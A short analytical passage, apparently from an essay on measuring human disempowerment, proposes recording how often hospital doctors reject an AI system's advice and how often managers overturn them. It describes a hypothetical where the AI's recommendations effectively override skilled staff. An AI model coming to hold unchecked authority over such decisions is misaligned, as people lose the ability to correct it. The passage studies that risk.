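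Testing people's skills wouldn't show whether they still had power, because a hospital's doctors could be excellent and have no authority to overrule its AI. To measure disempowerment, researchers would also have to record how often staff reject the system's advice and what happens next. If doctors rejected it in one case in twenty and managers reversed most of those decisions, the doctors would have little authority over treatment, even if they were as skilled as before.
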